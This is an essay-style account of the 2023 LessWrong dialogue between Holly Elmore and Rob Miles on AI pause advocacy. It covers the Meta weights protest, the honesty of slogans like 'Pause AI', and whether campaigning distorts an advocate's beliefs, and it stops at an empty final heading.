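# The 2023 LessWrong dialogue between Holly Elmore and Rob Miles on AI safety advocacy

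## How the dialogue came about

In October 2023, Holly Elmore and Rob Miles held a long conversation about whether people who fear advanced AI should campaign against it in public. Elmore was organizing street protests for a pause in AI development. Miles made YouTube videos for a general audience about AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. jacobjacob, a user of the web forum LessWrong, brought them together and published the conversation there on 20 October as *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*.

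Elmore and Miles both feared that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, might pursue ends that have nothing to do with human values. Miles said he was convinced that pausing AI development would be better than not pausing. They differed over advocacy (public campaigning for a policy, including protests, slogans, petitions and contact with elected officials). Miles could not tell whether advocacy would help, and he disliked how it looked and sounded. Elmore had taken it up largely because almost nobody else around her would.

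### The forum, the format and the host

LessWrong is the main forum for rationalists, a community that values accurate beliefs and openness about uncertainty. Its members were discussing the dangers of AI long before most people had heard of them. The community's values make the forum an awkward place to recruit for a street protest, and much of the dialogue is about that awkwardness.

The format was new. The LessWrong team had run only about ten dialogues when it opened the feature to all users earlier that October. *Announcing Dialogues*, the post that introduced it, describes a dialogue as a conversation between a few invited people, unlike a post, which is a monologue, or a comment section, which anyone may join. The participants write in a shared editor and see each other's words as they type, so one can start replying before the other has finished. Neither can change the other's text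 without consent.

Elmore and Miles began by typing, with the host typing alongside them, and the early pages are full of bracketed asides on one another's half-finished points. After a short break, they switched to talking aloud, and the conversation was transcribed. The exchange about slogans is therefore mostly written, while most of the discussion about jobs and how activism looks is spoken. The spoken part has false starts, and a sentence from it is weaker evidence of a settled view than a sentence from an essay would be. The speakers added a few notes afterwards, one of which corrects a spoken claim, based on polls of Americans, about what the world's population wants.

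The host worked on the LessWrong team and argued in a post the following month, *New LessWrong feature*, that people hold many useful thoughts that are far from ready for a lecture, and that talking with a friend or colleague can bring them out. The host's own thoughts on AI safety protests were still unfinished, according to the introduction to the dialogue, though the subject seemed "possibly quite important". The opening question came from Miles, who had told the host beforehand that he did not understand how anyone becomes confident enough about anything to give it the energy that activism seems to need. The host was puzzled by this too, so Elmore began as the one arguing for a position.

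### The speakers and their moment

Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and had worked at a think tank. She had been involved in animal welfare all her life and had long been involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In a 2024 interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she said she had been hearing about AI safety for ten years but did no work on it until April 2023. By October she was an independent organizer. She later set up an American organization, Pause AI US, to continue the work.

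By his own account, Miles ran the only YouTube channel on AI safety for years, and he found it strange that the job had fallen to him. His LessWrong profile also lists the launch of AI Safety Info, a site that answers common questions, and a series of threads in which beginners could ask anything. So he did not object to telling the public about AI risk, but he had trouble with the step from explaining a danger to demanding a policy.

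Two events had made that step look possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people saw what a language model could do. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Polls soon afterwards found wide support for a pause among Americans, and Elmore told Miles that she cried with relief when she saw them.

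Until then, she told The Inside View, people in AI safety had avoided the public for what seemed good reasons. Ordinary people did not follow the argument, and a speaker who made it to a politician would seem mad and lose any influence they had. That left technical research and privately persuading the people building the systems. Elmore expected her colleagues to turn to campaigning once the polls had undercut the first reason, but most did not.

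Elmore said in the dialogue that the response to a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky finally moved her to act. Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, wanted an international halt to AI development that states would enforce as they enforce other treaties. People she had trusted to handle the issue responded with mockery and poor arguments. It reminded her of being a vegetarian child among adults who had never needed a good argument for eating meat because society already agreed with them.

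Elmore set out her case in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2023. She distinguished an inside game, which seeks change by working within institutions, from an outside game, which puts public pressure on them. She argued that the safety community had relied almost entirely on the inside game because AI risk used to lie outside the Overton window, the range of positions the public treats as respectable. The window had since moved, she argued, so the outside game was now possible, but few people were playing it. Her model was animal welfare advocacy, where companies agree to modest reforms more readily when more radical groups are also pressing them. She chose to demand a pause, meaning a global and indefinite halt to building more advanced AI until it is shown to be safe. This goes well beyond the six-month pause proposed in the letter, and it would shift the burden of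 proof from critics to developers.

In the essay, Elmore admits two serious risks: the issue could become partisan, and algorithms that improve during a pause could make the first big training run afterward a sudden leap. She also replied to the worry that protesters would harm colleagues working on the inside. Her historical examples are weaker support than they look, because abolition, votes for women, Prohibition and the campaign against drunk driving all got their laws. They show that advocacy can work but are little evidence of how often it does. Elmore partly conceded this when she wrote that, with stakes so high, even occasional success would justify the effort.

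### The protest at Meta

Her first protest was about the release of model weights, a narrower target than a pause. In July 2023, as Confino reported in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source* (2023), Meta made its language model Llama 2 free for research and commercial use. To do this, it published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI and Google kept their weights on their own servers and let customers send requests through an interface, where the company can filter what goes in and out. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and retrain it, including to remove its safety behavior. Elmore called the practice "irreversible proliferation" because the company cannot take the weights back if the model later proves dangerous.

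On 19 September Elmore posted *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* (2023), which opened with the claim that Meta's frontier models "are fundamentally unsafe". The next day Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected in the comments. He wrote that current models were nowhere near as dangerous as the systems that most people in AI safety worried about. He argued that "current models are not dangerous yet" was already a favorite reason for ignoring AI safety, so a protest that blurred the distinction between current and future models would do harm. He advised her to say plainly that she was protesting Meta's policy because of what later models might be able to do. Readers gave his comment 125 points and the announcement 114.

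Elmore replied that both things were true: people could already misuse the existing models, and releasing the weights of later ones would be worse. Ngo objected that one word now covered two very different claims, and that if the milder harms failed to appear, the false alarms would count against serious proposals for years. Tyler Johnston, who had worked in animal advocacy, sided with Elmore. He thought that most people would hear only that Meta's AI work was bad, that this was enough to create pressure, and that precision could wait until laws were being drafted.

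Ngo had the stronger case on whether the phrase "fundamentally unsafe" was accurate. insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) carried the press release for the protest, which lists findings that language models could help with phishing, cyberattacks and the planning of biological attacks. These are good reasons to worry about misuse, but they do not show that Llama 2 was dangerous in the sense that had brought most AI safety people into the field. The release's headline no longer applies "fundamentally unsafe" to Meta's models but to the sharing of model weights, which is close to what Ngo had asked for. A reader on LessWrong had also pointed out that Meta published a base version of Llama 2 with no safety training to remove. Elmore said she had not known this and would change her wording where she could, and the press release mentions the base version.

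The original announcement included a line accusing Meta of trading on the goodwill of the open-source movement, since the license on its Llama models was too restrictive to count as open source. Ngo thought this contradicted the rest of the protest, and Johnston agreed. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, argued that if Meta gave in and made its models truly open, the protesters would have to come back the next week and complain that things had got worse. Elmore called the point "maybe too subtle for a protest" and removed it two days before the event.

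Other readers doubted the choice of target, and one noted that three other companies were racing toward AGI while Meta lagged behind. But the narrow demand attracted people whom a call for a pause would have put off. Matthew Barnett wrote that he would attend even though he was vaguely against trying to stop AI development at that time, because he thought releasing weights was a separate and worse problem. Outside the safety community, many rejected the demand altogether. IEEE Spectrum's report, excerpted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*, contrasted the protesters with people who believe that only an open approach can make AI trustworthy.

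The protesters met outside Meta's office on Howard Street at four in the afternoon on 29 September. They chose the time so they could talk to employees on their way home. Miles attended with a sign that read "Careful Now", partly because, as he said in the dialogue, he was not sure what else he could fully endorse that would fit on a sign. When The Inside View's interviewer later recalled about ten people, Elmore corrected the number to 25. The press took far more interest than she had expected, almost more than she could handle. She suspected that many reporters already had things they wanted to say about Meta and that the protest gave them an occasion to say them.

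Elmore's message got attention, but it also caused confusion. She told Miles that she had made her core message, that Meta should not share its model weights, as simple as she could, and had provided places where people could read the full statement. The amount of confusion still astonished her. Some people disliked the activist tone, and others found the message too technical. Someone on Twitter implied that she was racist, reasoning that she must think foreign companies couldn't build models as powerful as Meta's. She did not believe this was a good-faith reading, and she concluded that if a message leaves any room for misunderstanding in a charged setting, someone will exploit it.

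Elmore is the only source for the accusation, and she named neither the accuser nor the post. Insult aside, the objection is reasonable, because Meta's restraint would achieve less than the protesters hoped if developers abroad could build equally strong models. Sympathetic readers of her announcement had also been confused ten days earlier, so hostility doesn't explain all of the confusion. Even before the protest, Elmore had begun to suspect that model weights took too much explaining, and she planned to build her next events around the words "Pause AI".

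The next protest was on 21 October, one of seven around the world ahead of a British government summit on AI safety. The host published the dialogue the evening before, linking to the protest in the first lines and inviting readers to it at the end. The conversation must have taken place in the three weeks between the two protests, while Elmore was still sore from the first and busy with the second.

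### Reception

The dialogue did well on LessWrong. It has 162 points and 30 comments in the list of posts by its host, who is now called Bird Concept. Two earlier dialogues the host took part in have 173 and 46 points. This dialogue is also the highest-scoring post on Miles's profile.

The site's editors curated the dialogue, promoting it to the whole readership, including an email list of more than ten thousand people. The email went out a few days late because the software was mangling dialogues. The editor who announced the decision thought that people drawn to LessWrong were much more likely than most to find advocacy distasteful, and that much of this distaste was bias. But the editor also thought there were real arguments about advocacy's risks and downsides, and wanted a second dialogue on how the safety movement could have an advocacy arm without distorting how the forum thinks.

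The dialogue does not appear in the ranked results of LessWrong's review of 2023, part of an annual vote on which posts from an earlier year have lasted. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, users had written 6,264 posts that year and nominated 662 of them. The ranked list has more than two hundred titles, and the site would display the top fifty. The dialogue is most likely missing because it had no written review, which the rules in *The 2023 LessWrong Review* required for a post to reach the final vote. Bird Concept's list shows a review for another of the host's 2023 posts but none for this one. The dialogue's subject evidently did not rule it out, since Yudkowsky's *Time* article, which he had reposted on the forum, came sixth, and a post about speaking to congressional staffers came fiftieth.

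## Whether a short slogan can be honest

Miles was uneasy about protests partly because a sign has little room for nuance. He joked about a stereotype he associated with the web comic xkcd, in which protesters carry giant signs full of tiny text setting out exactly what they mean. (Readers looked for the comic and could not find it.) AI policy seemed to him so complicated that he saw at least a 20% chance of any given policy making things worse, and yelling for it anyway felt "almost dishonest".

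The worry is that anyone who shouts a slogan for an AI policy will seem surer than they are, even if they could defend every word. An honest speaker shows only as much confidence as the evidence supports, and nobody has grounds for certainty about AI policy. But a slogan shouted in the street sounds certain and has no room for a percentage.

Elmore first answered that advocacy is closer to ordinary speech, in which people don't qualify every statement. When Miles later suggested that a group seeking wide support might have to sacrifice some correctness, she replied that it sacrifices specificity instead. "Pause AI" leaves open how long the pause would last and how governments would enforce it. A person can be unsure about both and still firmly support the broad aim.

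Elmore is right that a less specific claim deserves more confidence. I can be sure that a friend lives in France without being sure that she lives in Lyon. But a demand is different from a description, because the person who makes it doesn't get to choose which version legislators adopt. It is almost certainly true that some possible pause would be good, but that claim is too weak to be worth campaigning on. Miles's 20% applies in full to the stronger claim that whatever pause we get will be good. Elmore's own view was between the two, since she thought that most conceivable versions of a pause would be good. That is a judgement about policy, and it needs support beyond the fact that the slogan is short.

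Some people worry about a pause that covers only some countries. A commenter on the dialogue predicted that Russia and China would treat an American and European pause as a chance to get ahead. PauseAI (2024), an international campaign group that takes its name from the slogan, urges individual countries to pause now, but admits in the same proposal that it cannot expect them to hold back for long unless others do too.

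Elmore's second answer was that people who see the sign change their minds about something more general than the policy. She argued that they conclude that AI is dangerous, that there is a solution which doesn't involve building it, and that they can realistically support that solution. Miles could be much surer of the danger than of any policy, so the sign might convey something he did believe. But Elmore had no evidence about what people concluded, and the misreadings of her protest at Meta suggest that this is hard to predict. And if a slogan gets credit for the true conclusions people draw from it, it must also be faulted for the false ones.

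### Spending the spare words

One of the three participants brought up *You Get About Five Words*, a LessWrong post on how much a message can hold as its audience grows. Someone who talks to one colleague for three hours every workday can get through 4.3 million words in a year. Ten colleagues might read 200,000 words, and a thousand people might read one blog post. A message meant to coordinate thousands can hold about five words. The post warns that its numbers are made up or poorly sourced. In a later comment on the version titled *You Have About Five Words*, its author guessed that the true limit was between two and seven words. He added that if you don't compress a message yourself, other people will do it for you and may distort it.

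In a five-word slogan, "Pause AI" leaves three words for a qualification. The first suggestion was "PauseAI: but not sure", and the verdict in the editor was "that's a terrible idea". A passer-by would learn that the protester was unsure, but not whether the doubt was about the danger of AI, the usefulness of a pause, or its timing.

Elmore agreed that a word that narrowed the demand would be a better use of the space, and three candidates came up. "Frontier" is the industry's term for the most capable general-purpose models, so "Pause Frontier AI" wouldn't cover a program that reads medical scans. But the term would puzzle most people outside the industry, and Elmore didn't want a technical word. "Pause AGI" names exactly what frightened both speakers, but the acronym is no easier to understand, and a company can always reply that its next model isn't AGI. Elmore liked "Pause God-like AI",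 which needs no technical knowledge, though she expected some people to object that an AI can never be like a god. Nobody mentioned that a company could accept this demand and carry on as before, since it wasn't yet building anything it would call godlike.

Elmore's general complaint was that qualifiers create more opportunities for confusion when people already basically have the right idea. Someone replied that whether people did have the right idea "might be what's at issue".

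A later post, *Schelling points in the AGI policy space* (2024), gives Elmore some support. A Schelling point is an option people choose without consulting each other, because each expects the others to choose it. "Shut it all down" can work this way. If campaigners add a condition, such as evidence that AI models are deceiving people and seeking power, anyone who repeats the demand can change the condition to suit themselves. A limit on computing power has the same weakness until one number becomes the obvious choice. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* describes the same problem. The group wants to leave very narrow models alone but has not defined "narrow", because there are strong incentives to stretch the definition.

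This is a good reason to expect a bare demand to survive lobbying, but it doesn't make the demand clear. Elmore told The Inside View that the blogger Scott Alexander's term "surgical pause", meaning a pause timed for the most useful moment, was causing her a lot of problems. She didn't want a pause timed that way and had told Alexander to list her under "stop" in his classification. *Deconfusing Pauses* makes the related complaint that people use "pause" both for a long-term moratorium on AGI and for a slowdown that buys time. If specialists were confused about the word, the public was unlikely to agree on its meaning.

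### Who has to prove what

The most serious objection in the dialogue was that people might take "Pause AI" to mean a halt to all AI development and deployment. That would delay harmless narrow AI (AI built for a limited task) that could improve or save many lives. Elmore replied that she thought she did mean development and deployment. Above all, she wanted to shift the burden of proof onto developers, and she wasn't sure there was a safe way for them to meet it.

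Other statements of the demand are narrower. Elmore told The Inside View that she meant training runs that use significantly more resources than today's. PauseAI's *FAQ* says that the group does not want to ban all AI, and that almost all existing systems and most future ones would remain legal. So the slogan covered demands that differed in scope, and Elmore herself did not always describe the scope the same way.

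For Miles, this was closer to a crux, a point on which the disagreement depended. He thought that most AI had been good and would stay good for at least a while. Society's usual way of handling problems seemed adequate to him. A company releases a system, people discover that it is biased and yell at the company, governments step in, and the company fixes it. He thought that if developers had to show that a system had no problems at all before releasing it, many other problems would stay unsolved for longer. Elmore asked what would happen if a powerful AI's early mistakes were too big to correct.

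Miles granted that the danger grows with the power of a technology and the speed of its development, and that protest is one of the ways society corrects its mistakes. But he thought AGI differed in kind from earlier technology. If it automated research, it might produce fifty years of inventions in one year. He also thought ordinary technology, including narrow AI, mostly turns out well because it helps people get more of what they want, and most people want good things. AGI might instead advance its own goals, which could be almost anything.

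So Miles had strong reasons to shift the burden of proof for AGI and much weaker ones for everything else. Elmore's principle needs a boundary between the two, which the slogan doesn't supply, and it also needs a standard of proof. As was acknowledged later in the conversation, nothing is safe if "safe" means zero risk, so someone has to decide how much risk to accept for how much benefit. Elmore thought advocacy could avoid this question because most people are risk-averse about such things. That may be enough to win support for a pause, but it isn't enough to determine when the pause should end.

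Readers argued over the same boundary. One compared building AGI to visiting your family on a plane whose engineers think it has a more than 10% chance of failing catastrophically. Another replied that narrow AI was like texting your parents instead, and that campaigners should be careful not to stop the texting. The first reader thought the benefits of narrow AI were too small, compared with the possible catastrophe, to justify a weaker message, and that any exemption would invite companies to present something big and very capable as technically narrow.

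Elmore's preferred solution was to stop treating technology as a single thing. In the dialogue, she linked to her 2023 essay *The "technology" bucket error*. A bucket error is the mistake of lumping separate ideas together, like a child who thinks that misspelling a word means she can't be a writer. "Technology" covers plows, hair clips, computer viruses and nuclear bombs, so its average record is weak evidence about AI, which could as easily be classed as a weapon or an alien mind. Matthew Barnett replied that "technological progress is good" can still be a sensible rule of thumb, like "lying is bad", if strong evidence can override it. Julian Hazell thought a 10% chance of catastrophe would be enough to override it, even if the other 90% led to abundance.

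Miles could accept nearly all of this, and himself doubted whether "techno-optimist" was a coherent position. But he used the good record of ordinary technology as a reason to keep AGI separate, whereas Elmore thought an advocate didn't have to be fair to the whole category.

### One strong argument or several

Miles objected to arguments against AI that would also have condemned the internet. People have long argued about new technology, and he feared that listeners would treat AGI as more of the same dispute and stop listening. If an advocate makes three points, opponents can answer the weakest and "appear to win", but if the advocate makes only one strong point, they have to answer it or ignore it. Richard Ngo had raised a similar worry before the Meta protest.

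Elmore agreed that this happens in argument but doubted that it happens in a campaign. She saw many reasons to pause, from the old fear that machines will take people's jobs to the fear that AI will usurp us. She conceded that pro-technology people might dismiss AGI along with earlier scares, and that a good record might matter a lot to them psychologically, but said many people don't think technology has always turned out well.

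I think Miles and Elmore were each right about a different audience. Miles was picturing a debate, where one bad argument makes a skeptical listener doubt the others. Elmore was picturing a coalition, where an illustrator joins because of copyright and never has to defend the claim about extinction. Pause AI US did later attract artists, actors and climate activists alongside people who feared extinction. This shows that different arguments can recruit different kinds of people, but not how a legislator would react to the combination after hearing one of the weaker arguments refuted.

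Miles wanted different groups to represent different positions. He thought there should be a group of proud Luddites who dislike where technology in general is going, and he wanted to yell at them. He didn't want them in the same group as the people making claims he agreed with. He said sane people held each of these positions, and the public debate should have room for them all. Separate groups would ease the pressure on any one slogan, since each group could ask for what its members actually believed. But in October 2023 so few people were campaigning that one organization had to cover a broad range of opinion, and Miles felt he couldn't criticize it too hard because it was good for its voice to be there.

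### When vague becomes misleading

Elmore's distinction between specificity and correctness leaves out true but unspecific statements that mislead because listeners predictably fill the gap with something false. A seller who says that a car "has had some work done" when its engine was replaced hasn't lied, but knows the buyer will assume minor repairs.

On this test, the slogan does well on enforcement and duration. Few people who glance at a sign form a firm belief about how inspectors would monitor data centers, so most don't fill in the missing details. The slogan also holds up against Miles's first worry, that it makes its holder look certain. One commenter on the dialogue borrowed Wittgenstein's idea of language games, in which the same words mean different things in different settings. People know that a protest sign doesn't contain every nuance, so they needn't read it as a claim of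 certainty. The commenter still wanted advocates to raise their standards and saw a risk in taking this reasoning too far.

A slogan as short as "Pause AI" is most likely to mislead people about scope. The March 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, had a more specific title and covered only the training of models larger than GPT-4. Yet within days, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) had to explain that the letter did not call for a ban on all AI research or on products already in use. By October, an advocate had reason to expect people to misread a shorter slogan the same way. An advocate who wants to halt only frontier training ought to correct that misreading whenever there is room.

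Elmore wanted people to have accurate ideas about AI, but she could communicate only so much, so she put the warning first. She was not much concerned if this left people with a view tilted toward danger. That seems to me a fair rule about emphasis, just as a sign warning of thin ice needn't mention that skating is fun. But a slogan does need to make clear which AI it is warning about, and it has misled a passer-by who thinks the protesters want to ban medical software.

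Vague wording can hide a radical aim as well as exaggerate a modest one. Leahy and Gabe complained that too many people they spoke to wanted AGI progress to stop but advocated only what seemed feasible, choosing their words tactically while avoiding outright lies. Elmore's slogan is more candid, because she did want AI paused.

The community had a similar dispute in 2025 over a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some readers thought that such an unqualified title broke the norms of group reasoning. Raemon (2025) defended it as probably true in *The title is reasonable*, despite being less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares. The book can at least explain that "it" means superintelligence built with current understanding, while a protester has to hope that people will look up the explanation behind a slogan.

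### Engineers and legislators

Some readers worried more about what a simple message would achieve than about whether it was honest. One saw a massive tradeoff between nuance and reach, because the general public won't follow a complex argument and the powerful people who could follow it won't come to a protest. This reader thought the movement should simplify its message or accept staying small. By this standard, "Pause AI" was already a good slogan.

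Another commenter replied that dumbing the message down would lose the support of machine learning engineers and researchers, and could lead the public to press politicians for shallow responses that signal concern without helping. The response was that hopes of steering government precisely were "dead on arrival". On this view, there are many more ways to cripple AI progress than to speed it up, so a push in roughly the right direction might be enough, though with a lot of collateral damage. The critic countered that the inside game was already producing results and allowed for more nuance. The critic also warned that crippling progress might leave AI to whichever country or company cared least about safety.

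Nobody in that exchange answered the point about engineers, which is a serious omission. Engineers are the people most likely to notice an imprecise slogan, and a pause would need some of them to say publicly that it was workable. The worry about shallow policy has a better answer. Elmore had argued before the dialogue that advocates should convey the spirit of a law and leave its letter to legislators and policy specialists. PauseAI US later divided its work along these lines, between protests, which carry the general message, and lobbying. It describes that message as pausing "frontier AI training", so the technical word that Elmore kept off the sign appears in the longer text.

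## Whether advocacy helps, and what it costs the advocate

Advocacy could do harm even if its slogan misleads nobody. In the conversation that jacobjacob and colleagues published, Miles accepted that a pause would be better than no pause, but he doubted that campaigning for one would improve the world. Elmore had just heard the opposite view from a co-organizer of the October 21 protest, who wasn't sure that a pause was good but was more confident that advocating one was.

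Elmore's September essay offers a reason for the co-organizer's odd-sounding position. She argued that a loud demand for a pause makes milder rules, such as licensing and monitoring, easier to pass. A campaign could therefore do good without ever winning a pause. She may be right about the effects, but the tactic raises an awkward question about honesty, because the protester may be demanding something he doesn't want.

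### The chance of making things worse

Miles estimated the chance that a given AI policy would do harm as "at least 20%". Whether that risk should stop anyone depends on how large the harm would be compared with the benefit. The following illustration uses invented numbers for a policy with an 80% chance of doing good and a 20% chance of doing harm.

| Good done if it works | Harm done if it backfires | Expected result |
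|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 8 − 4 = +4 |
| 10 | 40 | 8 − 8 = 0 |
| 10 | 60 | 8 − 12 = −4 |

The good outcome is four times as likely as the bad one, so the policy has a negative expected value only if the harm is more than four times the benefit. If the chance of harm were 40%, that threshold would fall to one and a half times the benefit. The illustration also assumes that the policy helps whenever it doesn't hurt. If it had a 40% chance of helping, a 40% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of hurting, the threshold would be twice the benefit.

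Whether these odds are good enough for someone who fears extinction depends on how much a pause would gain. If it would prevent a catastrophe, the harm and the benefit are about the same size, because the worst a pause could do is cause that same catastrophe. But a pause might gain only a few months and hand the lead to a developer who cares less about safety, and then the harm could easily be more than four times the benefit.

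Miles also had doubts about advocacy itself. He could break down a technical problem, but he found it hard to tell even whether advocacy would do good or harm. Political systems seemed chaotic to him, and the situation had been unprecedented in one way or another for at least a century. Some people have read a lot of history and believe they know how to influence events, but they get few chances to test their theories. If campaigning is as likely to set a pause back as to bring it closer, its expected effect on the chance of a pause is zero, however good the pause would be.

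Elmore thought protests help because people see at once that the protesters find something unacceptable, which they might not get from a blog post weighing the pros and cons. She thought people also assume that anyone who knew of a danger to the whole world would be out in the street. She said people, including her, had been confused that AI safety researchers weren't there.

The effects of Miles's preferred alternative to advocacy turned out to be uncertain too. He had always felt that speeding up alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) and helping the relevant people understand the situation were obviously worth doing. He reconsidered the second because it is difficult to tell an AI company to take AGI seriously without also telling it that AGI is possible and very powerful. If uncertainty about the effect is a reason to avoid advocacy, it is also a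 reason to avoid much of the quieter work that safety people already do.

Miles said that cluelessness was no reason not to try. His trouble was that it didn't fit with the "fervour" he thought advocacy needs. Calculating expected value doesn't remove that problem, because it may justify joining a march without making anyone less unsure. A doctor can rightly recommend an operation that has a one in five chance of making the patient worse, but she shouldn't sound certain that it will work. Similarly, a protester who marches because the odds are good has no grounds for sounding certain of success.

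He also thought that someone who makes things worse by saying what they believe is in a much better moral position than someone who does so by scheming. That view favors Elmore, who wanted the pause she was demanding, over her co-organizer.

### Inventions and campaigns

Miles also thought that people pay too much attention to advocates and too little to technologists. He thought that inventing reliable birth control had a bigger impact than campaigning for women's rights. He expected us to get through the climate crisis mostly because of cheap clean energy, and he thought vegan activism might matter less than meat substitutes, once these were indistinguishable from farmed meat and slightly cheaper. People are very good at believing convenient falsehoods, he said, and technology can change what is convenient. He half remembered reading that the movement to abolish slavery gained more support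 where people had maple syrup and could do without sugar.

Elmore agreed with most of this. The participants called it the "efficient market hypothesis of history", after the theory that prices already reflect what everyone knows, so nobody should expect to find a bargain. But people do sometimes overlook things of value, and one of the participants had found $20 on the ground the week before.

In all of Miles's examples, an invention gave people a cheap way to do what campaigners were already asking for. A pause would require AI companies to go without AGI, and nobody has invented a substitute they would prefer. The nearest equivalent would be a cheap way to make AGI safe, and Elmore wanted a pause partly to gain time to look for one. Miles also granted that advocates had built support for funding research into clean energy and meat substitutes, so his examples don't fully separate the effects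 of invention from those of activism.

In a note he added afterwards, Miles wondered whether activists should look for places where technology and economics are already moving the right way and need only a push. He suspected that most of these places already had enough activists. Elmore replied that AI safety definitely did not have enough. Until recently, understanding the issue had taken technical knowledge, and the people who had it belonged to a social circle that disliked advocacy.

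Elmore's argument that almost nobody is doing advocacy is better than her claim that the present moment is unique, since campaigners for most causes believe that about their own moment. If almost nobody is doing a job, the first few people to try it may achieve a lot, even if the job matters less on average than inventing things. She added that few people can do technical safety work, while many more can campaign.

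She also questioned whether the technical problem was easier than the political one. Technical people may treat politics like a group project at school, where doing everything yourself seems easier than organizing the others, but school problems are artificially easy. Elmore expected real technical problems to be very hard because she had trained in biology, where the same procedure can fail sixty times and then suddenly work.

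A commenter thought that people had learned to distrust politics from most of history rather than from school, and gave covid as an example. Miles agreed that humanity had done brilliantly on the technical problem of covid but failed overall because of politics, though he wanted to consider more than one case. He asked how likely it was that researchers would solve alignment and politics would ruin the result anyway. He tended to see a properly aligned AGI as a straightforward win, but said he hadn't thought about it very deeply. Covid is a reason to doubt both that political campaigns will achieve much and that a good invention is enough.

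Miles later moved somewhat closer to Elmore's position. He told the podcast host Shapira, in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, that he had become "a little bit more political". Technical questions still interested him most, but he thought the outcome now depended more on what people do.

### The clean room and the mud

Even if advocacy helps the world, it might damage the people who do it. Miles compared working out a question that most people get wrong to making semiconductors, where you wear a mask, cover your hair, go through an airlock and never touch anything with your hands, because you are using delicate instruments and trying to be precise. He compared succeeding in politics to mud wrestling. He thought politics might be just as hard and valuable, but that nobody could do both at once.

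Miles described how advocacy can distort an advocate's own beliefs. Advocates choose a phrasing because it is persuasive, forget why they chose it, and end up believing the distorted version. They have a reason to sound more confident than they feel, and then to become that confident. They may also tie their identity to a claim, or leave themselves no way to back down, which makes noticing a mistake more painful. Miles caught himself doing some of this even though he was only explaining things in public, and he expected that he missed more than he caught.

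From this he concluded that there were three options: stick to truth and honesty, be pragmatic and get things done in politics, or try to switch between the two. The first two each give up something important. He thought switching wasn't viable either, because a commitment to truth doesn't allow exceptions for beliefs that happen to be useful, and people can't reliably keep the two modes apart.

The argument holds for people who change their beliefs to suit the audience, since they have given up on truth, but an advocate can keep the same beliefs and change only how much detail to give. Miles does this for a living. He told Shapira that he can simplify a great deal without saying anything false, and that he couldn't bring himself to say a false sentence in a video.

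His list of distortions is therefore more convincing than his three-way choice. It describes how a habit of speech could turn into a belief without anyone deciding that it should. People can guard against that risk with varying success, so someone who switches won't necessarily fail.

Elmore was sure that people can switch between advocacy and truth-seeking. She found rationalists "quite paranoid" about it, as if one step out of line meant they could never sincerely seek the truth again. It reminded her of scrupulosity, a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder she had struggled with. She had also come to the rationalist community fairly late, with her own sense of how much truth mattered, which had never depended on rules about how to speak.

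Elmore is testifying about her own judgement here, and she may have missed some of her distortions, just as Miles expected that he missed some of his. Her conduct before the protest at Meta is better evidence. Readers told her that she had a fact wrong about Llama 2 and that a line about open source undercut her message. She agreed to correct the fact and deleted the line, so she was still able to back down. But this was at the very start of her campaign, and Miles feared distortions that would build up over years.

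Elmore also denied that she was sliding toward whatever was easiest. Some people had warned her early on that protesting might corrupt her because it was too much fun. She had wanted some fun as a relief from thinking about doom, but protesting hadn't provided it. Her own community resisted it, the open-source machine learning community was "pretty nasty", and people who would never run a protest kept telling her how to run hers. When someone compared protesting to coming to school in a clown suit, she agreed emphatically.

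This is a good answer to the charge that she took up protesting for pleasure, but a weaker answer to Miles, since the distortions he lists can occur even when the work is unpleasant. Hostility can make them worse, because people who have sacrificed a lot for a position and been mocked for it find it harder to admit they were wrong.

One participant guessed that the clean-room attitude arose because, fifteen years earlier, seeing the danger of AI at all may have required people who cared only about what was true and not about how it looked. The most prominent people in the field had spent so long thinking this way that they might now be badly suited to advocacy. Elmore replied that she had needed some of the same virtues because the community so strongly opposed what she was doing.

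### Whether self-deception can be undone

A commenter almost agreed with the view that Elmore had called paranoid. He wrote that people can recover from mistakes made in anger or fear, but not from a deliberate decision to sacrifice truth. Elmore asked whether he had never done so as a child. He replied that he meant making yourself believe a falsehood or stop caring what is true, for example by redefining "green" until the sky counted as green. He didn't mean ordinary lies, such as denying that he had stolen from the cookie jar, and he heartily approved of lying to enemies to protect friends.

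He compared this to Gandhi taking a murder pill, a thought experiment from *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer, even for a million dollars. But he might accept a million for a pill that made him only 1% less reluctant to kill, and do some good with the money. If he decides that five such pills are safe and takes them, he will care a little less about pacifism, so he may then be willing to take five more. If this keeps happening, he ends up killing people in the streets of Delhi.

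The gradual version matches Miles's fear better than the commenter's single irreversible choice, because each small exaggeration slightly lowers the standard by which the advocate judges the next one. The essay's remedy is for Gandhi to commit in advance to stopping at five pills, for instance by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Miles's refusal to say a false sentence in a video is a similar limit, and an advocate could adopt it too. It wouldn't prevent misleading emphasis, but it is clear enough that other people could tell when the advocate had broken it.

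Elmore thought self-deception was a bad idea but reversible, since people who have wanted to believe something convenient do come back to wanting the truth. She also thought people can seek the truth about some things while deceiving themselves about others. She regretted this because it makes it harder to say what behavior is acceptable. That people can do both supports her claim that one lapse needn't ruin a person's thinking. It should also worry advocates, because self-deception would be most useful to them on the subject of their campaign, and their careful thinking about everything else could hide it.

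### Jobs and access

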